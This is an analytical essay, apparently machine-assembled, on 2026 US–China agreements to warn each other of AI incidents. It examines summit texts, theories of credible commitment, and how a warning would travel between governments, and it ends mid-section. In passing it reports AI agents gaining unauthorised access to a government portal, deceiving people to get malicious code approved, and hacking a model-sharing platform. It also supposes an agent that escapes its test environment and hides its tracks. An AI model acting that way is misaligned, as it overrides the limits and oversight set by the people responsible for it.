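# AI risk-communication agreements between rival states when one side will not commit

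## The US–China AI incident channel and the terms needed to discuss it

On 20 September 2026, in New York, the United States proposed to China that the two governments warn each other about dangerous incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). This would be a risk-communication agreement, in which states tell each other about dangers or accidents without giving up the right to build anything. Rival powers have made such agreements about nuclear weapons and military encounters since the Cold War. They are easy to announce but hard to make work, because the other side gets a warning only if the government that had the accident decides to send one, and a government can accept the idea while leaving open what it must report and how soon.

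Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the proposal after hours of trade talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that Washington wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese readout (a government's own published summary of a meeting) gave much less detail. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote three sentences on the trade talks and then one on AI, saying only that the teams had "held dialogues on AI-related issues". The text, which ran in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), does not mention a mechanism or an American proposal.

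The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* that Bessent also announced an agreement to set up an AI dialogue, and that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said American export controls had not been part of the AI discussions. By the end of the day, the two sides had agreed to keep talking, but the Chinese government had not publicly answered the US proposal. One consultant quoted by ABC News prematurely called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome".

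### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The general language dates from May, when Donald Trump visited Beijing, the first trip to China by a US president since 2017. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. Over the summer the two countries quarrelled over AI. US officials and companies accused Chinese firms of building products by training on the outputs of American models, which the Chinese government denied. When US technology leaders called for slower AI development on safety grounds, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported.

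On 7 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that AI talks with the United States were weeks away. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the two sides were in communication about AI. ifeng's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026) reports no further answer.

The Chinese government became more definite on 24 September, four days after New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesperson, announced the two countries' first dialogue on AI had taken place and put it under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore responsible for AI incidents, for now. The foreign ministry seems to agree. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao when the dialogue would next meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese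 department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

The commerce ministry made its announcement during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its own list on the 26th. Both documents included an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that this looked like the American approach, which was narrow and centred on early warning, whereas China had always argued for something broader and multilateral. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue. Guo's reply does not mention the incident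 channel, at least as reported in etnet's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.

Little followed in public for six weeks. He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer on 6 November, but the readout in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) covers only trade. Bessent returned to AI on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The speech's main message was that Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent told the audience that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Bessent also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI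 Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. In November, then, the governments were still setting up the channel.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The two September texts

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its AI passage in full. The Chinese original is Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which lists eight points of consensus, the seventh of which is AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued an official English version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)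 reproduces.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" (人工智能) |
| Status of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose of the dialogue | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
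| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" | agreed to establish |

The English versions match almost sentence for sentence, which suggests that the negotiators worked from a shared draft. Some differences remained when each side published its version.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept writing "AI". The difference in wording is probably harmless while both governments mean the same thing, but researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to stay silent about the failure of an ordinary chatbot could therefore argue that it was not an "SI incident".

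The American text sets a looser date. A session in October would have satisfied its "by November" but not "in November". The Korea Times took the American phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the White House could count its promise as kept without a separate session of officials.

What both texts omit matters more than either difference between them. Neither text defines an incident, names an office or person at either end of the channel, sets a deadline for sending a warning, or attaches any consequence to silence. Within hours of the American release, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody could tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. As of 17 November, the public statements still left questions about staffing and follow-up unanswered,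 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

This leaves unclear whether the United States would have had to report two incidents from the same summer to China. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in August it came out that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved, according to ChinaTechNews. Bessent's description on 20 September covered incidents that could affect national security, but he did not specify whose, and neither summit text includes the phrase.

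Between New York and Washington, the *notification* mechanism Bessent had asked for also became a *communication* channel. Both governments announced it in those terms, and the White House did so in its own document, where it was free to choose its words. Even Bessent's November speech was about making sure that either side *can* warn the other, and nothing made public obliges either side to do so.

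### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent gave the fullest account of what the leaders settled about AI in Shenzhen, in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after the meeting. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he restated this as a rule that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview.

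These wordings differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target or a ship's automatic air defence. A rule about launching major operations would cover neither once a commander had approved the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raised the same question of whether one approval would be enough for an entire operation or a commander would have to confirm every strike. The US administration has not clarified this.

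The Chinese foreign ministry's readout was more cautious. Centrum.cz reports that the ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier, calling for AI development "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Compared with that statement, the Chinese side recorded no new commitment in Shenzhen.

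The two governments have published no joint text of the understanding. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also does not list AI among the subjects of a joint statement by three leaders, which covered United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and international courts. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither side has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The only accounts are Bessent's spoken description and a vaguer written readout from the other participant. The two are compatible, but a Chinese official could accept every word of the readout and still deny having promised what Bessent described.

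### The dialogue due in November

Only one report gave an exact date for the next session of the AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, put it on 27 November and said both governments had formally confirmed the date, but did not name an official who had done so. It also said the original understanding was for another round in the fourth quarter, which would move the deadline to the end of December. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as set for November.

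As of 5 December 2026, no public record that the session took place has appeared in English or Chinese, and no result is known. In a speech on 3 December about what should follow the Miami summit, Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, listed AI safety among the global problems on which the two countries should coordinate more closely. UDN's long report on the speech, *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」*, does not mention any dialogue the week before.

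The officials may have met quietly, or the session may have been delayed. The Chinese commerce ministry's record of announcing meetings promptly slightly favours a delay. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced it the next day, as Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* shows. It had also made the September AI talks public within four days. But AI incidents are a more delicate subject than farm products, so eight days of silence is weak evidence. Trade tensions may also have contributed to a delay. On 25 November the US government announced plans for new tariffs, with a rate of 20% for China, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Nothing on record connects the tariffs with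 the AI dialogue, but the same few officials handle both.

### Channels, duties and consultations

Much of the confusion over what the two governments have agreed comes from using one word, usually "hotline", for several different things.

An incident channel is a standing line for messages about AI incidents, with named people at each end. The United States and China have agreed to create one. It is unknown whether the channel exists yet, because neither country has published a name, an office or a report of a test message. A duty to notify is a promise to send a warning when an event passes an agreed threshold, and the trigger is the description of that threshold. A channel can exist without a duty to notify. Bessent's September proposal was a step towards such a duty, but the summit texts provide only for a channel.

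A consultation is looser still. Officials meet and exchange views, but neither side has to report any particular event to the other. The AI dialogue is a consultation. Officials could use it to write the triggers, but so far its only stated purpose is to discuss risks and benefits.

All of these can serve as confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct easier to interpret without reducing its forces or capabilities. So could the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects. The term refers to a measure's purpose, so a measure can qualify and still build very little confidence, as when both sides of a dialogue read out prepared statements.

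Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its promise, so the promise must be precise enough to show what would break it. An outsider could check "the next exchange will occur in November" if the governments reported their meetings, but even that check has failed for lack of information. No one can check a promise to communicate about "incidents" until the governments agree on what the word means. If a laboratory in either country had a serious accident tomorrow and its government told the other nothing, the other government could complain, but it could not point to a sentence that its rival had violated.

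### Warnings and limits

On 26 September, while the Chinese government was publishing its version of the deal, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and argued that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead (Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026). His remarks do not contradict the channel, because an agreement to warn each other does not require either side to limit development.

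A limit bars a state from building or training certain AI systems. It burdens the leading country most and applies at all times, and verifying it requires inspecting laboratories and data centres during normal operation. A warning agreement leaves both countries' programmes as they are and requires them to share information only when something has gone wrong. A government that rejects every limit can therefore still accept a warning agreement, as both governments did in September. The Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, is neither type, because it restricts how armies use AI but not how it is developed.

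Warning agreements are easier to sign than limits, for the reasons above, but they may be harder to police because of how they are broken. A state breaks a limit by doing something, which may leave traces that a rival can find, whereas it breaks a duty to notify by keeping quiet about an event the rival may never hear about.

In practice, the line between exchanging information and accepting limits is less clear. A useful warning has to describe what the system did, which can reveal how capable it is. Trump alluded to this in the same remarks: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Suspicion blurs the line further. UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展* reported that shortly before the New York talks, Wu Xinbo, a scholar of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that the American offer of AI talks could be another way of delaying China's progress. Wu and Trump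 each worried that engaging with the other country could put his own at a disadvantage. Some proposals would actually cross the line. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Comparing such rules is still an exchange of information, but a shared requirement that a model pass certain tests before release would be a limit.

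A noncommittal partner is a government that neither accepts nor rejects a proposal, or accepts it in words that leave its duties open. China's conduct in 2026 fits this definition well. Beijing gave AI a single sentence after New York and expressed respect for a term it did not adopt, and its foreign ministry passed a question about dates to another department. The United States also fits. Its president agreed to a channel and then told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up", and its fact sheet left out the notification that its Treasury Secretary had requested five days earlier.

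The clearest American case does not involve AI. In September, the US and Chinese armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and The Korea Times, citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

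## Why a government holds back, and which promises it can accept

The unfinished military memorandum shows why a noncommittal partner is hard to deal with. Chinese officers can see that Washington has not signed, but they have to guess why, and the right response depends on the reason. Pressure might move a government that is holding out for better terms, but it would do little if that government's departments were still arguing.

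A government may give a vague answer for at least five reasons. It may oppose the proposal, or want something else in exchange. It may fear that disclosure would expose a weakness or help foreign spies. It may be unable to report the required facts because private companies hold them. Or it may not have made up its mind.

| Reason | Conduct that would reveal it | Offer that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
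| Opposition | Refuses in every forum, whatever the terms, and proposes nothing instead | None on this subject; a smaller agreement, or one with other states |
| Bargaining | Warms or cools as another dispute goes well or badly | A concession in that dispute, or a clear statement that none will come |
| Fear of disclosure | Accepts meetings and phone lines but resists rules on what a message must contain | A short message about the danger to others, without technical detail |
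| Inability to deliver | Agrees readily, then reports late or learns of incidents from the press | A duty to report what the government knows, widened as it gains powers over companies |
| No settled view | Ministries contradict each other or pass questions along | Time, a trial period and a date for review |

A government might stay silent for any of the reasons in the table, and it can have several at once. Its rival can learn more by changing one term of the offer and seeing whether the answer changes. If a government that has stalled for months signs as soon as its rival removes the technical detail from the draft, it was probably worried about disclosure.

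### What the Chinese government objects to

The foreign ministry's "fear-mongering" remark may express less opposition than it seems to, given the question that prompted it. On 14 September a reporter asked about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic. Amodei had called for a global slowdown and written that it would require China's cooperation. He had also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesperson, replied that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

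Guo was therefore responding to a package that combined the slowdown with measures to keep China behind. The remark is weak evidence that Beijing opposes slower development as such, and it does not address warnings. Chinese state newspapers objected to the same package. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called the appeals from Amodei and two other American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The newspaper also objected to being left out, complaining that a safety framework without China was "not quite global". Global Times' editorial *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* called for a common safety framework, but also accused some people in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext for chip controls. Twelve days after Guo spoke, the Chinese government published its agreement to the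 incident channel.

If Beijing is bargaining, the obvious thing for it to seek is looser US controls on chip exports. Greer kept export controls out of the New York talks, although Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen them, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, Reuters reported. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

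China accepted the channel in September although it got nothing on chips, and after 16 November its Shenzhen readout still promised greater cooperation on AI. A government trading its cooperation on AI safety for chips would be expected to refuse the channel and become colder. The apparent delay of the November session is consistent with bargaining, but also with several other explanations. So China seems to ask for nothing in return for a channel without duties, though it may well do so for a duty to notify, which would be a greater burden.

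The fullest recent Chinese statement on the subject is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published it under the name Qing Yuan on the same day as the new chip rules. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

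Qing also complains that countries have no common standards for which software vulnerabilities to report, at what threshold, and under which disclosure rules. According to the essay, this delayed the response in 2026 to flaws in widely used open-source models, one of which harmed companies in dozens of countries. Qing is in effect arguing for agreed triggers, and the essay appeared in a party journal seven weeks after the two governments left triggers out of their texts.

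The essay is less encouraging about what to do next. Qing blames unilateral export controls for reducing trust between the major powers and stalling work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Warnings about a rogue frontier model would presumably come much later.

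It is unclear how far the essay speaks for China's leaders. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Xi's first known mention of losing control over AI was in a speech in July. The scholars in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell from that speech whether China's leaders share the worry about alignment, which is whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A government at this stage can sincerely agree to keep AI under human control without knowing which events it would want to report.

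Evidence for the other two reasons is thinner. The Korea Times reported that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political security and critical infrastructure. An official with that worry would hesitate to tell Washington which Chinese system had failed and how. As for the ability to deliver, Chinese regulators rely on developers' legal obligations, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA, so they can get some of the facts about a failure. They can learn less about failures of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer may never learn what a copy did abroad.

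The evidence here best supports the explanation that China is vague about incidents because it has no settled view. Outright opposition is the least likely explanation. The chip dispute is the most likely obstacle to any more demanding commitment.

### What the US government refuses

Trump has consistently refused to accept limits on AI. On the day Guo answered the question about Amodei, Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, The Korea Times reported. At the APEC summit on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). His administration has made no commitment to slow development. Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China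 won the AI race, The Business Times reported, and he told CNBC after Shenzhen that the United States must stay ahead.

A negotiator should take this as real opposition to global rules and to any slowdown, but not to every safety measure. In the same APEC speech, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as regulation did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, The Epoch Times, 2026). On 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), even the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Shenzhen has him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", though it describes no specific safety mechanism.

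Trump rejects rules from a global body but accepts, at least in conversation, rules that he and Xi make together. The Chinese government prefers to make them through the United Nations. This disagreement need not block an incident channel, since only two governments have to run it, but it could block a plan to extend the channel to other countries.

The American position on disclosure is divided. Bessent told reporters in New York that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, Stanciuc reported. Six days later Trump said he did not want to open up American AI. US security agencies have their own reason to be wary. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns"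 to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless, but American officials who believe the accusation will not want to send Beijing a description of how a model got round its safeguards.

The administration is also divided over chips. Reuters reported that Bessent had voiced differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over how far to restrict them, though he played these down after Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times, Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs. Because his staff worked on the controls that Chinese officials most resent, those officials may reasonably wonder which policy he speaks for when they discuss incident warnings with him.

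Washington's ability to keep its own promises is also doubtful. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI is a private company, so any warning to China would have depended on what it knew and told the US government. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element of the American proposal.

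A Chinese negotiator would gain little by asking Trump for a slowdown. Asking for warnings is more promising, because the obstacles are disagreement inside the administration and worries about disclosure. A trial period would help with the disagreement, and a short message format would help with the worries about disclosure.

### The military-AI declarations

The United States and China have shown their attitudes to written commitments at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose documents have no legal force. The United States endorsed the 2024 document but China did not, and neither endorsed the 2026 document.

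About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague in 2023, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. China dropped out in Seoul the next year, when the text became a "blueprint for action". The United States dropped out in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, when the text grew to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Spain's foreign ministry later listed 45 in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still fewer than the Seoul blueprint, for which RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counts more than 60.

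Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and the US administration had changed since Seoul. Given these other possible causes, the fall in support is consistent with countries objecting to more concrete policies but does not prove that they did so.

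If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump and Xi agreed in conversation nine months after A Coruña to a principle much like the one about human responsibility. Either government may have disliked another of the 20 items. It is also possible that both could accept the idea as a private understanding between two leaders but not as a published commitment to dozens of states.

### How a promise gains force

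No outside authority enforces promises between governments. A promise is credible when breaking it would harm the government that made it, or when making it required a sacrifice that an insincere government would not have made. The political scientist James Fearon called these tying hands and sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader who ties hands makes a public commitment, and voters, legislators or colleagues punish the leader only if it is broken. A leader who sinks costs spends resources at the start, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover them. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war because a leader who has made a public threat finds it hard to retreat.

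Fearon had threats and military commitments in mind, where everyone can see whether a leader has backed down. But a government can break a duty to notify without anyone noticing. Suppose a government gains 10 units by hiding an accident and would lose 40 if exposed as a promise-breaker. If the chance of exposure is one in five, the expected loss from hiding is 8, so the government hides the accident. If the chance rises to three in ten, the expected loss is 12, and the government does better to report. Tying hands therefore works for warnings only when the other side has some means of finding out.

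A government can try to show good faith by accepting a sunk cost, which it bears whether or not cheating would be discovered. It could build and staff an office that answers at any hour, or disclose an embarrassing past incident without being asked. Such a step separates honest governments from cheats only if the sacrifice is greater than what a cheat would gain from being believed and smaller than what the agreement is worth to an honest government. A cheat who expects to receive warnings for years without sending any might gain a great deal, so an honest government might have to sacrifice a lot to prove good faith. Spending on an office also makes reporting easier, because the government then has trained staff.

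Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which agreement to have, then enforce it. Enforcement is easier when both expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But the same expectation makes bargaining harder. If the terms will last for decades, each side has more reason to hold out for better ones, and both may hold out so long that they get no agreement.

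This fits what happened in September rather well. The two governments went from an American proposal to parallel announcements in less than a week. Because the result contained almost nothing to enforce, neither had much reason to fight over the wording. They would have more reason to fight over a trigger, because a list of reportable events might suit one country's industry better than the other's, and both would expect the list to last. An expiry date or an early review would make the list easier to agree on, since a bad bargain would not last, but it would also weaken enforcement somewhat for the same reason.

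### From a spoken understanding to a statute

The legal form of a promise affects the consequences of breaking it. The table starts with the form that has the mildest consequences. The middle column gives American procedure, because the forms differ most there.

| Form | Who must approve it in the United States | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding | The president | The other leader's trust; the breaker can deny the promise |
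| Parallel statements | Each government's own officials | Embarrassment, because critics can quote the government's own words |
| Non-binding memorandum | The officials who sign it | More embarrassment, because both signed one text |
| Executive agreement | The president, often without a vote in Congress | A breach of international law, and doubt about the country's other agreements |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | The same, plus the anger of the legislators who approved it |
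| Domestic law | Congress and the president | Penalties, lawsuits or inquiries at home |

The Shenzhen understanding belongs in the top row because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The September channel belongs in the second row.

Governments often choose the weaker forms of agreement deliberately. Charles Lipson explained in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that informal agreements are quick to make, easy to change and less conspicuous, and that they let leaders avoid a ratification fight. For the same reasons, they are easier to abandon. Each state knows that a treaty puts more of its partner's reputation at stake.

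Cold War leaders used even the weakest forms of commitment, such as oral promises and separate statements, for serious matters. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles would leave Turkey, but refused to put the deal in writing. The missiles were gone by the following spring. In 1977, as an interim agreement on nuclear missiles ran out, Washington and Moscow each announced separately that it would keep respecting the limits. But both cases concerned large weapons that the other side could count, so a breach would have been hard to hide. A state that broke an oral promise to report software failures could hide the breach more easily.

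The stronger forms do not guarantee anything either. The United States lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after the six months' notice that the treaty required, which gave Moscow time to prepare.

The ranking also suits the United States better than China. American courts, journalists and opposition politicians can punish a president for breaking a law. Chinese courts do not check the party leadership, so a Chinese statute binds companies and junior officials far more than it binds Xi. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats face punishment from fellow members of the elite, but foreigners struggle to see it. An American negotiator might therefore value a Chinese regulation mainly because it makes laboratories report to Beijing. That would help China keep a promise to pass on the reports, but it would not make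 Beijing more willing to do so.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered a finer scale in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), which rates an arrangement by how far it creates a legal obligation, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. Hard law scores high on all three, and an arrangement becomes softer as any of them weakens. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts governments' freedom of action, which is an especially serious drawback in matters of national security. Softer arrangements let states that are unsure of the consequences learn before they bind themselves.

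The September texts score low on every count, but an agreement can be precise without being legally binding. Neither government is likely to let a court judge its handling of an AI accident, and a treaty would need Senate votes that Trump has shown no interest in seeking. They could still write an exact list of reportable events into a non-binding memorandum. For warnings, precision may be more useful than legal force, because an official deciding at night whether to call the other capital needs to know what counts as an incident much more than whether the document is law.

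### When precision helps

An explicit commitment is better for verification than a vague one, but it is not better as a general rule, because a hesitant partner may refuse it and accept nothing in its place. There is some evidence of this in the REAIM numbers. If Bessent had insisted in September on a duty to notify, with deadlines and definitions, the two governments might well have announced only a dialogue.

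Vague terms can hide a disagreement until an emergency, when each government is likely to read it as bad faith. For example, two governments can both welcome a channel for "incidents" when one is thinking of cyberattacks and the other of rogue models. The Shenzhen understanding carries the same danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If that happened, both leaders could still believe they had kept their word.

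Two analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about whether trust had to come first. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, thought that anything substantive would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought that a notification mechanism required only an admission that both countries were vulnerable, not strategic trust beforehand. Sun listed named points of contact, a classification of incidents, and emergency procedures as useful steps.

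Sun has the better argument for the least demanding items on that list. Exchanging names and telephone numbers reveals nothing about a country's models and doesn't commit it to reporting anything in particular. A government that refuses even this gives useful information about its intentions. Chen's caution applies more to classifying incidents, where precision begins to create duties. The governments could start with a few unmistakable events, such as an AI system attacking the other country's power grid without human orders, and leave doubtful cases to a later review.

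The two governments could also write down where they disagree. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the American and Chinese governments set out their conflicting views in separate passages, then listed what they agreed on. A similar text on AI might record that the United States considers a certain kind of event reportable and that China does not. This would not bind China to anything, but it would stop American officials from mistaking later silence about such an event for a broken promise.

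### The shallow-promise objection

Even if the channel opens and neither government ever violates its terms, the agreement may have changed little about what they do. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their agreements with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs and his colleagues argued that states may keep their agreements because the agreements require so little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In trade, for example, the lower the tariffs that two countries agree on, the more each can gain by quietly raising its own, and the stronger the punishment must be to prevent it. A record of easy compliance with shallow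 agreements is therefore weak evidence of whether states would keep deep ones.

The incident channel is an extreme case because, without a duty to notify, a government that never sends a warning complies fully. A deeper agreement would lead governments to send warnings they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Reports that criminals have misused a model add little if both countries already want help catching them. A government would add much more by reporting that its own military system had behaved unpredictably, but it has strong reasons to hide this.

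Downs and his colleagues were criticising Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, whose *On Compliance* (1993) already contained much of an answer. The Chayeses attributed most failures to comply to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and the time that policy changes take, rather than to deliberate cheating. They recommended regular reporting, technical help and discussion of disputed cases instead of sanctions, which were expensive and seldom used. They also saw negotiation as a process in which governments explore and sometimes discover their interests, so an agreement can change what a state wants even if its first terms are modest.

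The best way to get AI warnings from a government depends largely on why it stays silent. If officials do not know what counts as an incident, or never heard about one from the company, the Chayeses' remedies are right, and punishment would only make the officials more defensive. If they know what happened and prefer to conceal it, clearer definitions will not help much, and Downs and his colleagues are right that the government has to face consequences for concealment. The public record on China and the United States points more to unsettled views and missing information than to planned deceit. But neither government has yet had to decide whether to tell the other about a serious AI accident of its own, and the record on vague promises cannot show how either would choose.

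## How a warning travels from a laboratory to the other capital

A government can warn a rival only about accidents it has heard of, and AI accidents usually start inside private companies. Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent, a system that runs programs and uses websites on its own to complete a task. The agent escapes its test environment and starts breaking into computers in Shanghai. Dealing with this takes eight steps.

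| Step | Who acts | How long it may take | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company's monitoring staff, or the victim | Minutes to days | Nobody is watching, or the agent hides its tracks |
| Report to the home government | The company | 1 hour to 15 days, depending on the law | The event falls outside the legal definition |
| Judgement against a trigger | A duty officer with technical advisers | Up to 48 hours under the world's health rules | The governments never agreed on a trigger |
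| Clearance to disclose | Security, foreign-policy and economic officials | Hours or weeks | One agency objects |
| Transmission | The sending office | Minutes | Nobody knows whom to contact |
| Acknowledgement | The receiving office | Minutes, if someone is on duty | Nobody answers |
| Reply | Officials in the receiving government | Hours | The reply needs clearance too |
| Follow-up | Technical staff on both sides | Days to weeks | Interest fades once the danger has passed |

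Neither government has published procedures for the incident channel, so the times from clearance onwards are estimates. The times for the earlier steps are more certain because they are based on existing rules and the accidents of 2026.

### Noticing the accident

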